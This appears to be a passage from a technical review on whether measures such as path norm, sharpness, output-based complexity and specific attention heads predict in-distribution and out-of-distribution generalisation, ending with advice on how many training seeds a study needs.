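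Later work found these measures less reliable. Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, trained ResNet-50 classifiers on small pictures of clothing and changed the optimiser or its learning rate. These changes barely affected test error but could reverse the path norm's trend as the number of wrong labels increased. With one optimiser, the path norm kept growing after training accuracy reached 100%, while with another it slowly fell. Comparing path norms across model sizes therefore requires matched training settings and stopping points.

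They had more success with a measure based on the probability that randomly drawn weights fit the training data, which is related to the exact-solution volume used for length generalisation. It distinguished easier from harder data sets. But it doesn't depend on the trained weights, so it has the same value for every seed of a given architecture and can't explain why some seeds succeed and others fail.

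Combining sharpness and complexity may help explain generalisation. In *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?*, Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) took pairs of models in which one was lower on both measures, and counted how often that model still had the larger generalisation gap. Across four pooled architectures, this happened in 29.9% of such pairs when they measured complexity by the size of the weights, but in only 2.1% when they used the size of the model's outputs on fixed data.

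The improvement makes sense, because networks can compute the same function with very different weights. It also suggests that researchers studying model size should prefer measures based on outputs. The combination still failed for one type of network, a WideResNet without batch normalisation, where it put about 31% of the pairs in the wrong order.

### Do these measures work on shifted data?

All these results concern the ID gap, which is tiny when every model fits both the training and test data. There is less evidence on OOD data, and most of it is discouraging for the older measures. *Predicting Out-of-Domain Generalization with Neighborhood Invariance* (2022) reports that norm measures often had zero or negative correlations with OOD generalisation.

 

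Sharpness is also a poor predictor of OOD generalisation. *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (2023), which mostly studied transformers, found that sharpness correlated more with training settings such as the learning rate than with generalisation. In several cases, sharper models had lower OOD error. Sharpness also did not reliably predict which copies of BERT avoided shortcuts.

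Li and colleagues did better by looking for signs of a particular rule. Using only ID strings, they searched the bracket models for attention heads that distinguish positions where more brackets have closed than opened from all others. Among the two- and three-layer models, 96% of those with such a head scored above 50% on the OOD test, and 68% of the models that scored above 50% had such a head.

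They also tested how well different predictors rank models that were not used to fit the predictors. Each score below is the probability that a predictor ranks a randomly chosen model that learned the nesting rule above a randomly chosen one that did not, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Predictor | Random held-out models | Held-out combinations of depth and weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| Depth, number of heads and weight decay | 0.95 | 0.54 |
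| Presence of a nesting-related head | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| General attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |

The drop from 0.95 to 0.54 is weaker evidence against predicting from hyperparameters than it looks, because the test made it almost unavoidable. All 30 models in a held-out combination have the same depth and weight decay, so only the number of heads can be used to rank them, and it barely matters. A fairer test of a size-based model would compare its predicted success probability at a new size with the share of runs that succeed at that size.

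The attention results are still useful because they distinguish between models of the same size. In a further test on 79 question-formation models, all with about 19 million parameters, a similar kind of head scored 0.76, whereas parameter count would score exactly 0.5. These predictors are far from perfect, though, and choosing the right head required knowing the competing rules in advance.

The heads also may not cause the behaviour they predict. Li and colleagues found that flattening the attention patterns in the bracket models made those with one kind of nesting-related head follow the nesting rule more often. A correlation like this can help forecast OOD behaviour among similar models, but it may fail when the architecture or training changes.

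### When many seeds are unaffordable

Pretraining a large language model 93 times at each size would take too much compute. One alternative is to randomise and retrain only part of a finished model, as Zhao and colleagues did with two Qwen models. This measures how much outcomes vary after a particular pretraining run but not how much they vary between pretraining runs, so the full spread may be larger.

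Small models can help decide which larger models to train. If a version of the task that needs little compute shows a minimum depth or a dip at medium widths, the larger study can test for the same pattern at a few well-chosen sizes. The small models' success rates may not carry over, but this test is more informative than a single run at each of many sizes.

Some claims also take far fewer runs to test than others. A single success can refute the claim that models below a certain size can't generalise, but failures are much weaker evidence for it, since a size with a 45% chance of success would fail five times in a row about 5% of the time. If the scores form a single cluster, comparing means takes fewer runs than comparing success rates. Detecting a difference of one standard deviation takes only about 16 seeds per size.

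Researchers can add seeds in stages, starting with ten per model size and continuing only where the result is unclear. They have to plan the stages and adjust the significance threshold in advance, because testing after every batch and stopping at the first p-value below 0.05 would produce too many false positives. Checkpoints from one training run can't replace extra seeds, since they share the same starting weights and most of their training history.

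If only one to three runs per size are possible, the study should publish every score and limit its claims to those models. It can still report which model did best on the shifted data, but not how often another model of that size would do the same.
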